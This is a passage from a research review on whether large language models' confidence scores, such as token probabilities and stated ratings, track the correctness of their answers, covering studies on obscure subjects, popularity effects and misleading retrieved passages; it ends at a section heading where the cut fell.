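*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured token probabilities on free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. At temperature 1, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens predicted correctness on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85.

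Cacioli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about correctness the score removes:

share removed = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H(correctness) is the entropy of correctness, which is highest when half the answers are right. I(correctness; confidence) is the mutual information, or how much that entropy falls once the confidence score is known. The share of entropy removed is 0 if the score gives no information about correctness and 1 if it identifies exactly which answers are right. On trivia, the share ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, and on a second set of questions it ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. So a confidence score with an AUROC of about 0.8 can leave most of the uncertainty about which answers are right.

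Token probabilities were still useful for picking out correct answers. Base Llama 3 answered 48% of trivia questions correctly, but its accuracy was 74% on the half of its answers with the highest token probabilities. For Gemma 2, the same selection raised accuracy from 63% to 80%. Token probabilities were least informative on science and technology questions for all four models.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. This result came from a fault in the automatic scoring, which often marked a correct answer wrong if it appeared inside a longer sentence. The scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the labels, Mistral's accuracy on trivia rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from most informative of the four models to third. The rank correlation between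 accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on trivia and was 0.00 on the second set of questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

The new labels also contain errors. Human checkers found that 18% of the answers the corrected scorer still rejects are right. These errors matter for any study of confidence, because a correct but badly phrased answer can look like a confident mistake. The broad finding that token probabilities carry information about correctness is much safer than any ranking of the four models.

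### Right and wrong answers to equally hard questions

A model's confidence could be higher on right answers than on wrong ones just because some questions are easier. A better test compares right and wrong answers when the evidence is equally strong. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, attempted this with 45 invented patient cases. The evidence pointed to probable Alzheimer-type decline in 18 cases and to cognitive problems caused by depression in another 18. The other nine were deliberately ambiguous and had no correct diagnosis. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, received each case in three formats, chose a diagnosis and rated its confidence.

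The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, and its confidence ratings distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.876. After adjustment for evidence strength, evidence quality and prompt format, confidence was 5.15 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Taken at face value, this suggests that the ratings contain information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the case.

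But 93.5% correct out of 108 means only seven errors. All seven came from moderately strong Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting or incomplete evidence, and because each case appeared three times, they involved at most five different patients. The 5-point difference could therefore reflect peculiarities of a few cases that the adjustment didn't account for.

The estimates for the effects of the evidence itself come from more trials. Missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting information lowered it by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits the accessibility model, since incomplete cases provide less material, while conflicting cases provide plenty of material that points both ways. In the moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, the model was right in four of nine trials, but its confidence averaged 73%.

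### Knowledge of oneself or of hard questions

A model could judge correctly that a question is hard without having any information about its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of knowledge in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and then checked whether they could.

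They compared the models in pairs. If models have information about themselves, one that answers "yes" when asked whether it can answer a question should do better on that question than one that answers "no". They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.037 on factual questions and 0.072 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Even these small correlations can be misleading, because a strong model that always answers "yes" and a weak model that always answers "no" will produce a positive correlation even though their answers don't depend on the question. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

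The exception arose because models trained to reason were often solving the problem before answering whether they could solve it, and the correlation came from pairs in which only one model had this training. A judgment based on an attempt can be useful, but it is not the direct self-knowledge that Moran and Whiting were looking for.

They also compared several ways of predicting which questions a model would get right, using one typical model on each benchmark (two for the factual questions). The first score was the share of "yes" replies among 20 yes/no judgments from the model itself. The second was the share of all the models that said "yes". The third came from a simple classifier that used features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its judgment, such as the number of times it used "maybe" or "wait".

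| Questions | Model | AUROC, its own judgments | AUROC, all models' judgments | AUROC, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Mixed subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
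| Facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Facts | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The group predicted a model's success better than the model did in every row but one, where the two were almost equal. Outside law, the models' own judgments were still better than chance, so they contained information about correctness, most of it apparently about which questions are hard for language models in general. The classifier sometimes did better still, but it had learned from answers marked right or wrong. On the law questions, features of the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.662.

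Even the models' shared judgments of difficulty were not very accurate. On the factual questions, the main scale along which the models' judgments varied had a correlation of 0.59 with the main scale of actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

People seem to do a little better. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked students about their feeling of knowing answers they could not recall, then gave them memory tests such as recognising or relearning those answers. A student's own feeling of knowing predicted their results better than other people's average feeling of knowing, which suggests some knowledge of what they themselves had learned. However, the share of people who could recall the answer was a better predictor than the student's own feeling. People may do better than models partly because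 their experiences differ, while many language models learn from much the same text and so have less individual knowledge to detect.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, reached a more positive conclusion using tests adapted from research on animals. The tests measure whether a model can use its confidence in a task, without relying on self-reports. Models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of this ability, though it was coarse and depended on context. Their token probabilities also suggested an internal signal that could underlie the ability.

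The two results are compatible. A model could use an internal signal to decide when to answer even if that signal mostly reflected how hard the question is for any model. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as metacognition, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) observes that researchers have reached little consensus on this.

### Could the information be a by-product of retrieval?

Token probabilities are the clearest indicator of correctness when a model answers without reasoning first. Agreement among samples can be at least as informative, as the semantic entropy results showed. Stated confidence ratings are less informative than token probabilities in models that don't reason, and perhaps about as informative in models that do. Answerability judgments are usually better than chance, but mostly because some questions are hard for every model.

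None of these scores requires a separate process to monitor correctness. A token probability comes from the same computation that produces the answer, and Cacioli describes it as a measure of fluency. It therefore resembles the ease of access in Koriat's experiments, which made students more confident in correct letters without any checking. If correct answers usually get stronger support inside a model than wrong ones, token probabilities will separate the two for the same reason.

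Unlike a by-product of retrieval, Hart's directory would stay accurate when retrieval went wrong. Deceptive questions, where the wrong answer has the stronger support, are therefore the best test for such a monitor. The experiments on models described here did not analyse these questions separately, so even their highest AUROCs fit both theories. The limited evidence from elsewhere favours a by-product. The correctness classifier in Gemma 4 added little to what the outputs already showed, and GPT-4.1 nano's confidence hardly fell when the evidence conflicted.

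A model can also get information about correctness by checking its answer, which differs from both direct access and retrieval. If it solves an equation and substitutes the result back in, it has a reason for confidence that does not depend on how much it retrieved. This may be part of what the reasoning models were doing on MATH. Without documents or tools, a model cannot check a date or a name in a similar way, because it can only compare it with other things it has retrieved.

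## Does confidence fall when the subject is obscure?

All four accounts predict that a model will be less confident about an obscure subject than about a famous one. The model has less to recall, the name is less familiar, repeated answers should agree less often, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. A drop in confidence therefore wouldn't show which account is right, but level confidence would be evidence against all of them. In the results so far, token probabilities fall somewhat on obscure subjects, while stated ratings often barely move.

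### Popularity and accuracy

Outsiders can't count how often a subject appears in a commercial model's training data, so they usually estimate its popularity from public sources. For their 2023 question set PopQA, Mallen and colleagues used views of a subject's Wikipedia page. That same year, Kandpal and colleagues instead counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Both groups found that models are right more often when these counts are higher. Other researchers count the languages in which Wikipedia covers a subject, or the statements about it in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia.

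A subject's rarity affects a model's token probabilities. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that 22 open models assigned to names without any context. The rank correlation between this probability and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. *TailNLG* (2026) also reports higher perplexity for little-known subjects, meaning that models predicted text about them less well. But a model can assign a low probability to a name and still continue fluently once the name is in the text.

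Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review why models learn rare facts badly. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, so the expected adjustment from a fact depends on how common it is:

expected adjustment from fact f ∝ p(f)

p(f) is how often the fact f occurs in the training text. A fact that occurs 10,000 times has about 1,000 times the influence of one that occurs 10 times, and later training on other text can overwrite the rare one. Rare names also tend to split into more tokens, and the network stores rare facts in representations that overlap heavily with those of common facts.

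Training also rewards sensible guesses. If a model has learned nothing about a person in 18th-century France, it can still reduce its training loss by predicting a typical occupation, such as peasant. A language model may have plenty of plausible material about an obscure subject's category, whereas the accessibility model assumes that an obscure subject brings little to mind.

### Token probabilities and popularity

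In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared popularity with confidence directly. They asked up to six models who had directed a film, who had performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models were GPT-3.5 and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

They measured the popularity of the subject, and of the answer the model gave, by the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered each. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention the subject and that answer together. For each count, the table shows the range across models of its rank correlation with confidence, after controlling for the other two.

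| Count | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Popularity of the given answer | −0.01 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.24 | −0.18 to 0.13 |
| Articles mentioning both | 0.17 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.61 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Confidence was lower for less popular subjects in every case, but only slightly. The raw relationship is probably stronger, because famous subjects also appear alongside more answers, and the analysis removes that effect. For films and songs, confidence depended much more on how often the subject and the given answer appear together. The researchers could learn little from this count for birthplaces, because hardly any articles mention both a given player and a given city.

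The pattern also held among wrong answers, where the correlation between confidence and the number of shared articles was 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. A model might name a film's producer as its director and be fairly confident because the film and the producer are often mentioned together. This is close to what the accessibility model predicts. However, the evidence is only correlational, and Wikipedia is a stand-in for training data that the researchers could not see.

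Koriat compared students' judgments with a simple count of letters, and Ni and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. The researchers used each score to label answers as probably right or wrong, then checked how often the label was correct. Where a model got very few or very many questions right, they first balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Basis for the label | Films | Songs | Birthplaces | Average |
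|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Popularity of the subject | 70.3% | 68.3% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
| Articles mentioning subject and answer | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| Token probability and shared articles | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.9% | 82.6% |

The model's confidence was a much better guide to correctness than the subject's popularity, so token probabilities carry information that popularity does not. For films and songs, the number of articles mentioning both the subject and the answer was a better guide than confidence. But an article often mentions a film and a person together because that person directed it, so the count partly measures whether the answer is true, not only volume.

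### Stated ratings on obscure subjects

Stated ratings are worse than answer probabilities at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On PopQA, which contains many obscure subjects, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for ratings and 0.83 for probabilities when models answer without reasoning first. Reasoning models had an AUROC of 0.68 for ratings and 0.88 for probabilities. The calibration error of the ratings was 0.59 without reasoning and 0.71 for reasoning models.

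Confidence can be poorly calibrated on very rare subjects and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, asked models to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms and other findings. Eight small open models put the right disease first in about 40% of cases when it was relatively common, but in no more than 4.6% when it affected fewer than one person in 100,000. (The models did less badly when each disease counted equally instead of each patient.) Their stated confidence on the rarest diseases was far too high, but its AUROC ranged from near chance to 0.90 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

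Even perfect ranking would not have made these small models reliable. If a model is right in a share p of cases and a doctor accepts its answer in a share c of them, the accuracy of the accepted answers has a ceiling:

highest possible accuracy = min(1, p / c)

At an accuracy of 4.6%, only 46 of 1,000 patients get a correct diagnosis. If the doctor accepts the 100 most confident answers, at least 54 of them will be wrong, however well the confidence score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

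Jiang and colleagues defined rarity by the number of patients, not by how much has been written about a disease. When they compared rare and common diseases with similar amounts of text, the difference in accuracy remained, although they had few such pairs. Their results are therefore clearer evidence of overconfidence on a hard task than of an effect of obscurity.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), an audit of product recommendations, gives the clearest report of unchanging confidence. Ravikumar gave four models a list of 30 items that a user had recently bought, watched or visited, and asked each to recommend ten more. The models rated their confidence in each suggestion from 0 to 100, and Ravikumar checked whether the suggestion existed in the relevant catalogue of films, Amazon toys or local businesses.

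Ravikumar also divided the users by the popularity of an item that each had chosen but the model had not seen. On Amazon, the share of suggestions that matched a real catalogue item fell from 52.1% in the more popular half to 28.2% in the less popular half for Mistral Large, and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average confidence hardly changed, so calibration error rose by about as much as accuracy fell, from 0.342 to 0.588 for Mistral and from 0.238 to 0.349 for Claude.

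Confidence also varied little across catalogues. Over the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%, while average confidence stayed between 67 and 86. Most of the variation in confidence was between models, as if each had a usual rating that it gave whatever the task. When Ravikumar discarded the suggestions with the lowest ratings, the share of missing items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points.

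This is strong evidence that the ratings did not follow accuracy, but weaker evidence about retrieved volume. The popularity groups are based on what the user had chosen, not what the model suggested, and every prompt contained 30 items, so the model always had a similar amount of supplied material. Ravikumar thinks the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item was in the catalogue. A suggestion missing from the catalogue could also be a real toy. The program that checked the suggestions made errors too. Its results differed from a human's on about 22% of the Amazon items in a validation sample, although these errors largely cancelled out in the overall rate.

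### When the wrong answer is the famous one

Abdallah and colleagues varied the popularity of the answer rather than the subject. They took 12,210 questions with known answers and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, some well known and some not. From these they built several four-option versions of each question, and gave the most popular option in each version a popularity score of 1. In one version, the wrong options were chosen at random. In the "popular trap", all three were more popular than the right answer, and in the reverse version all three were less popular.

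Abdallah and colleagues grouped the models' choices by popularity. Confidence, measured by the probability of the chosen letter, was about 0.54 to 0.59 in every group. Accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. They describe this as a strong association between familiarity and certainty.

Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the design of the trap questions. If the right option scores 0.35 and the wrong ones score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, a model that chooses any option scoring above 0.7 must be wrong. In the trap versions of questions from one source, MuSiQue, accuracy was 46% for choices scoring up to 0.3, 57% for those between 0.3 and 0.7, and 4% for those above 0.7. Accuracy drops suddenly where right answers become scarce, rather than declining steadily as options become more familiar.

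The flat line for confidence doesn't support a link between familiarity and certainty either. If familiarity made models more certain, they should have been more confident when they chose popular options. Two effects may have cancelled out, with familiarity raising confidence and wrong options lowering it. The reverse version helps check this because its right option is the most popular one.

On the largest set of questions, the correlation between confidence and the popularity of the choice was negative for 21 of the 22 models in the trap version and positive for all 22 in the reverse version. Confidence therefore tended to be higher for right answers, whether they were popular or not. Familiarity isn't needed to explain these results, but it could still have a small effect, since the correlations in the reverse version were weak (0.04 to 0.17) and popularity and correctness were much more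 closely linked in the trap version.

It is also unclear how much an option's popularity affects whether models choose it. Making the wrong options famous did not lower the average accuracy of the 22 open models, which was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the trap version with famous ones, and 43.3% in the reverse version. On MuSiQue, however, stronger models did worse in the trap version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random options, 58.7% in the trap version and 67.3% in the reverse version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar results.

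### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence on obscure subjects also has a statistical explanation that does not involve memory. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence is a simple difference:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

If confidence changes less than accuracy from one test to another, models shift from underconfidence toward overconfidence as the tests get harder. Claude's average confidence rating in the recommender audit was about 73. A model that always gave that rating would be 26 points underconfident when 99% of its answers were right and 33 points overconfident when 40% were right. The audit found this pattern in all four models, which were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

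*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in 11 models. In its LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which they will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

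For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. On a straight line through these two results, confidence rises by about 5.6 percentage points for every 10 that accuracy rises. Confidence would match accuracy only at about 66%, and the models would be overconfident on anything harder and underconfident on anything easier.

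Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't respond at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was practically constant.

LifeEval has no obscure subjects. Its questions concern the same kind of person whether the guess must be within one year or 20, so the amount the model can recall should hardly change. Overconfidence still appeared on the hard questions. Finding that a model is more overconfident about rare diseases or obscure toys is therefore no evidence that its confidence follows retrieved volume. Researchers need to check whether confidence itself changes, and whether it changes with the amount retrieved when accuracy is held constant.

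LifeEval also shows that stated ratings can change a lot, as the average fell by 46 points when the task became harder. That difficulty was clear from the question, because a one-year margin is plainly stricter than a 20-year one. The wording of a question about an obscure novelist doesn't show how hard it is, so the model has to detect its ignorance from what it recalls or fails to recall. This may be why reasoning models did so well on LifeEval while reasoning models' ratings on PopQA were still poor, although the two studies tested different models.

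### Why ratings might stay high

The accessibility model could still be right if language models retrieve as much material about obscure subjects as about famous ones. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three language models for all the facts they knew about each of 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, and told them to return an empty list if they did not know the subject.

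| Model | Subjects it described | Statements | Statements per subject described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | about 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | about 7 |

Models can produce a lot of material about a subject without having learned anything about it, and this also happens when the subject is real but obscure. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 wrongly attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and wrongly placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. A model making such errors can draw on what it has learned about American houses and architects in general.

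Ni and colleagues' results on basketball questions suggest that this material can also keep token probabilities high. When GPT-3.5 gave a wrong birthplace, it usually chose from a small set of well-known cities. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs. Average confidence in wrong birthplaces across the models was 0.74. A famous city is an easy guess for any player, so the model need not be less confident when the player is obscure. The material doesn't have to include the right answer. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), when the model made a confident error on an obscure question, the right answer was often far down its list of candidates.

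General knowledge of the category can't explain every result, though. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 78 of the 100 invented subjects, so at least some models produce less when they have less information. If a high rating for an unknown subject always counts as a sign that the model retrieved plenty of material, no result could count against the theory, so a test has to measure the amount retrieved separately from the rating.

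Another possibility, which Ravikumar's results favour, is that stated ratings don't measure retrieved volume. When the prompt drew the models' attention to the catalogue of local businesses, both suggested more real businesses, but Llama's average rating rose from 75 to 86 while Claude's fell from 67 to 53. The new wording also changed the suggestions, so this did not test confidence alone, but it is hard to see why the amount retrieved would have risen for one model and fallen for the other.

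On PopQA too, the probability of an answer separated right from wrong much better than the stated rating did, so the models had useful information that their ratings mostly left out. A lack of information about obscure subjects therefore can't fully explain the poor ratings. Kumaran's finding that ratings partly reflect a readiness to stand by an answer suggests what else they may measure.

The two kinds of confidence score probably have different explanations. Plausible guessing from general knowledge is a good explanation for high token probabilities on obscure subjects. Stated ratings that hardly change more likely depend on the model's general tendencies and the wording of the prompt. Neither result fits the simplest form of the accessibility model, which predicts low confidence on obscure subjects.

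### Measuring how much a model knows

A better test would measure retrieved volume independently of whether the answers are right. Popularity is a poor measure because it affects how much a model has learned, how familiar the name is and how accurate the answers are.

Researchers can avoid this by teaching a model a known number of facts. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people. Each person had written one to eight entries of random details, such as the time of day, and each entry appeared as a separate document. The researchers then asked the models to recall all of a person's entries in order, and accepted a reply only if it had the right number of entries and no errors. To teach the models this task, they included the answers for 90% of the people in the training data, then tested the models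 on some of the others.

Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes leaving some out and sometimes inventing more. Larger models usually stopped at the right number if they had trained on enough people's diaries, and they did about as well with eight entries as with one. The models recalled entries more easily when the researchers put all of a person's entries in a single document, so part of the difficulty was combining facts learned separately.

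Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models can gauge how much information they have stored. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned which entry came last for each person and stopped there, without gauging the total. Either way, the number of stored facts affected their output. The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were, and they tested none with more than about 3 billion parameters.

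For real subjects, researchers have to estimate what a model knows. Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models to list every fact they knew about 500 subjects from Wikipedia, then compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. They calculated two shares:

precision = statements the sources support / statements the model made

recall = facts in the sources that the model stated / all facts in the sources

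Precision is similar to output-bound accuracy in Koriat's experiments, while the total number of statements is closer to the total number of clues. A model can have high precision but state few facts, as GPT-5 Nano did with a precision of 83% and a recall of 9%. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower precision (39%) but a higher recall (35%), though some of its unsupported statements may have been true but missing from the sources.

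The length of the list also depends on how willing a model is to guess. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 reason more, it went from 11 statements per subject to 23. Recall rose from 17% to 31% and precision fell from 71% to 54%, although the knowledge stored in its weights had not changed. The prompt may also have shaped the lists, because it told models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 to 10 for others. The number of statements therefore measures what a model produces on request better than it measures what the model has stored.

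A model's hidden states, its internal activity as it processes text, could provide an estimate of how many facts it has learned about a subject without asking it to list them. One classifier that predicts correctness from hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.88 on PopQA, and the features for known names in Gemma and Claude are a cruder version of the same idea. To measure volume, a classifier would have to predict the number of facts instead of the model's accuracy.

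Invented diaries would be a good way to train and check such a classifier, because the researchers would know the exact number of facts. They could also make the entries disagree. For example, one person's eight entries might all give the same home town, while another's gave eight different towns. A model should be about equally sure of both people's home towns if its confidence followed the amount it had learned, but much less sure of the second person's if its confidence followed consistency or correctness.

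## Does wrong or irrelevant material raise confidence?

To test what a model's confidence depends on, researchers can keep the question the same and change only the material in the prompt. This is a better test than comparing famous and obscure subjects, which can't settle the issue. If false material raises confidence without raising accuracy, information about correctness can't have caused the increase.

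| Material added | If confidence follows any material | If it follows related material | If it follows correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| True text about the subject | Rises | Rises | Rises if the text helps |
| False text about the subject | Rises | Rises | Falls if the text misleads |

Koriat's accessibility model fits the middle column best, because unrelated text supplies no clues to the answer. Familiarity would often produce the same pattern, because related text tends to repeat names from the question, much as Reder's priming did.

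### Cues placed before a question

Fu and colleagues report the most direct experiment in an appendix to their feeling-of-knowing study. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question correctly, then tested it on 1,460 trivia questions with short texts placed before them. They excluded any text that contained the correct answer so the model could not copy it.

| Text added | Answerability score | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
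|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% | +19 points |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% | −24 points |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% | +20 points |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% | −14 points |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% | +17 points |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% | +38 points |

Incorrect sentences raised the score more than twice as much as correct ones, although accuracy rose 10 points with the correct sentences and fell 1 point with the incorrect ones. This result resembles Koriat's letter experiment, in which wrong letters raised the feeling of knowing.

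The filter may explain why false sentences had the larger effect. A correct sentence could describe the subject but not name the answer, while a false one could name a wrong answer. A candidate answer might raise the score more than background information does.

Unrelated text cut the score by half or more, even though accuracy rose slightly. The amount of text alone therefore can't explain why the score rose in the other conditions. The score was 0.49 higher with related words than with unrelated ones, which is a large difference. But the accessibility model doesn't explain why unrelated text lowered the score instead of leaving it unchanged. Perhaps the language model treated the unrelated words as part of the question, or the prompts were too unlike those it was trained on.

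Fu and colleagues also looked at how the score varies among questions the model gets wrong. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong.

| Share of samples giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 840 | 0.413 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.486 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.571 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.591 |
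| 80–100% | 31 | 0.808 |

The score rose with the consistency of the wrong answer, as the self-consistency model would predict. Since none of the sampled answers was right, differences in the model's accuracy can't explain the rise. But the relationship was weak across individual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.24. Consistency also may not have caused the rise, because questions that draw one repeated wrong answer may also have more familiar subjects. And the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers among the 31 in the last row, as happened in Cacioli's study.

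Fu and colleagues tested only one trained model and did not run the same tests on a matched untrained one. Their training may have created this sensitivity to cues, or the original model may already have had it.

### Documents from a search

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models declined fewer questions when given such passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. All three models are now old.

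Much of that drop could be appropriate, since the passages often contained the answer. So Joren and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the passages were sufficient, meaning that they had enough information for a definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage that says he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it also said that he took the train to Marseille.

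When the passages were insufficient, the models declined to answer more often but still gave many wrong answers, often more than they declined. Answering without sufficient passages was not always a mistake, since the best models were correct on 35% to 62% of these questions. Correct answers came from what the models had already learned, from lucky guesses, or from a passage that supplied one missing step.

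These comparisons measure willingness to answer, not confidence. But Joren and colleagues also used the models' confidence to decide which answers to keep, and then added a label showing whether the passages were sufficient. The label raised the accuracy of the kept answers by up to about 10 percentage points, though it added nothing for Gemma 27B on one set of questions. Where the label helped, the models' confidence had not fully reflected whether the passages were sufficient.

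Unhelpful passages can also make models too cautious. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models refused to answer much more often when none of the passages helped, even on questions they could answer without any. Their accuracy on those questions also fell. Calibration was very good when at least some passages were helpful and worse when none were.

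In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the type of passage more precisely. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write irrelevant passages, related passages that did not contain the answer, and false passages that supported a wrong answer. Models then answered questions and stated their confidence. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of questions.

| Passages in the prompt | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
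|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.163 | 0.549 |
| Correct passage and two related ones | 0.142 | 0.580 |
| Correct passage and two false ones | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Related passages only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Liu and colleagues report average confidence for two models, and in both, adding irrelevant or related passages to the correct one raised confidence. They attribute the rise to the extra information itself. That would suggest that any material raises confidence, but it conflicts with the cue experiment, where unrelated text lowered the score. Among other differences between the experiments, Liu and colleagues measured ratings of answers, and the correct passage was always present when the ratings rose. Irrelevant passages might make a correct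 one stand out more, which could raise confidence for a reason other than volume.

Adding false passages to the correct one left average confidence about the same, although calibration became much worse. In one example, Llama was asked which planet a character from *The Simpsons* comes from. The correct passage named Rigel VII, and two false ones named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama noted that the passages disagreed, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage seemed the most direct, and gave a confidence of 80%. This is hard to explain if confidence depends on how well the available evidence agrees. In Nazzal's medical cases, too, conflicting evidence hardly lowered the model's confidence.

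With only false passages, AUROC fell below 0.5 on all four sets of questions, so Llama tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Koriat's theory predicts this reversal for deceptive questions. It probably occurred because Llama could answer correctly only by contradicting the passages, which fully supported its wrong answers. With only irrelevant passages, AUROC was 0.738. Llama could apparently ignore irrelevant text and rely on what it had learned, but it had much more trouble with relevant but false text.

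Retrieved documents affect models differently, even within one family, so an average over several models can hide opposite effects. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a study of medical questions, calibration improved for Phi and Qwen when a document contained the answer and got worse when the documents were unrelated. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became less accurate even with a document that contained the answer, while the 8-billion version became more accurate even with unrelated documents.

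Good documents can make a model much more accurate. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models judged how much confidence scientific statements deserve, and searching the web raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. When passages are usually correct, a model is usually justified in becoming more confident after reading them.

### A single wrong suggestion

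Naming one wrong answer may be enough to raise confidence, even without a whole passage. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents with limited tools for checking facts. Without a suggestion, their confidence averaged 45.5 and they were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw a wrong suggestion first, their confidence averaged 69.2 and they were right 34.0% of the time. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

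Models seem to be most open to suggestion where they know least. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), a model answered a question, made up ten alternative answers, and gave its confidence in each of the eleven. Normally only one can be right, so the eleven figures should add up to no more than 1. The total was higher on questions the model got wrong, as it was for GPT-4.1 on a difficult set of factual questions. A model with little information about a subject may have nothing to weigh against whatever answer it is asked about.

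### Reasoning that the model writes

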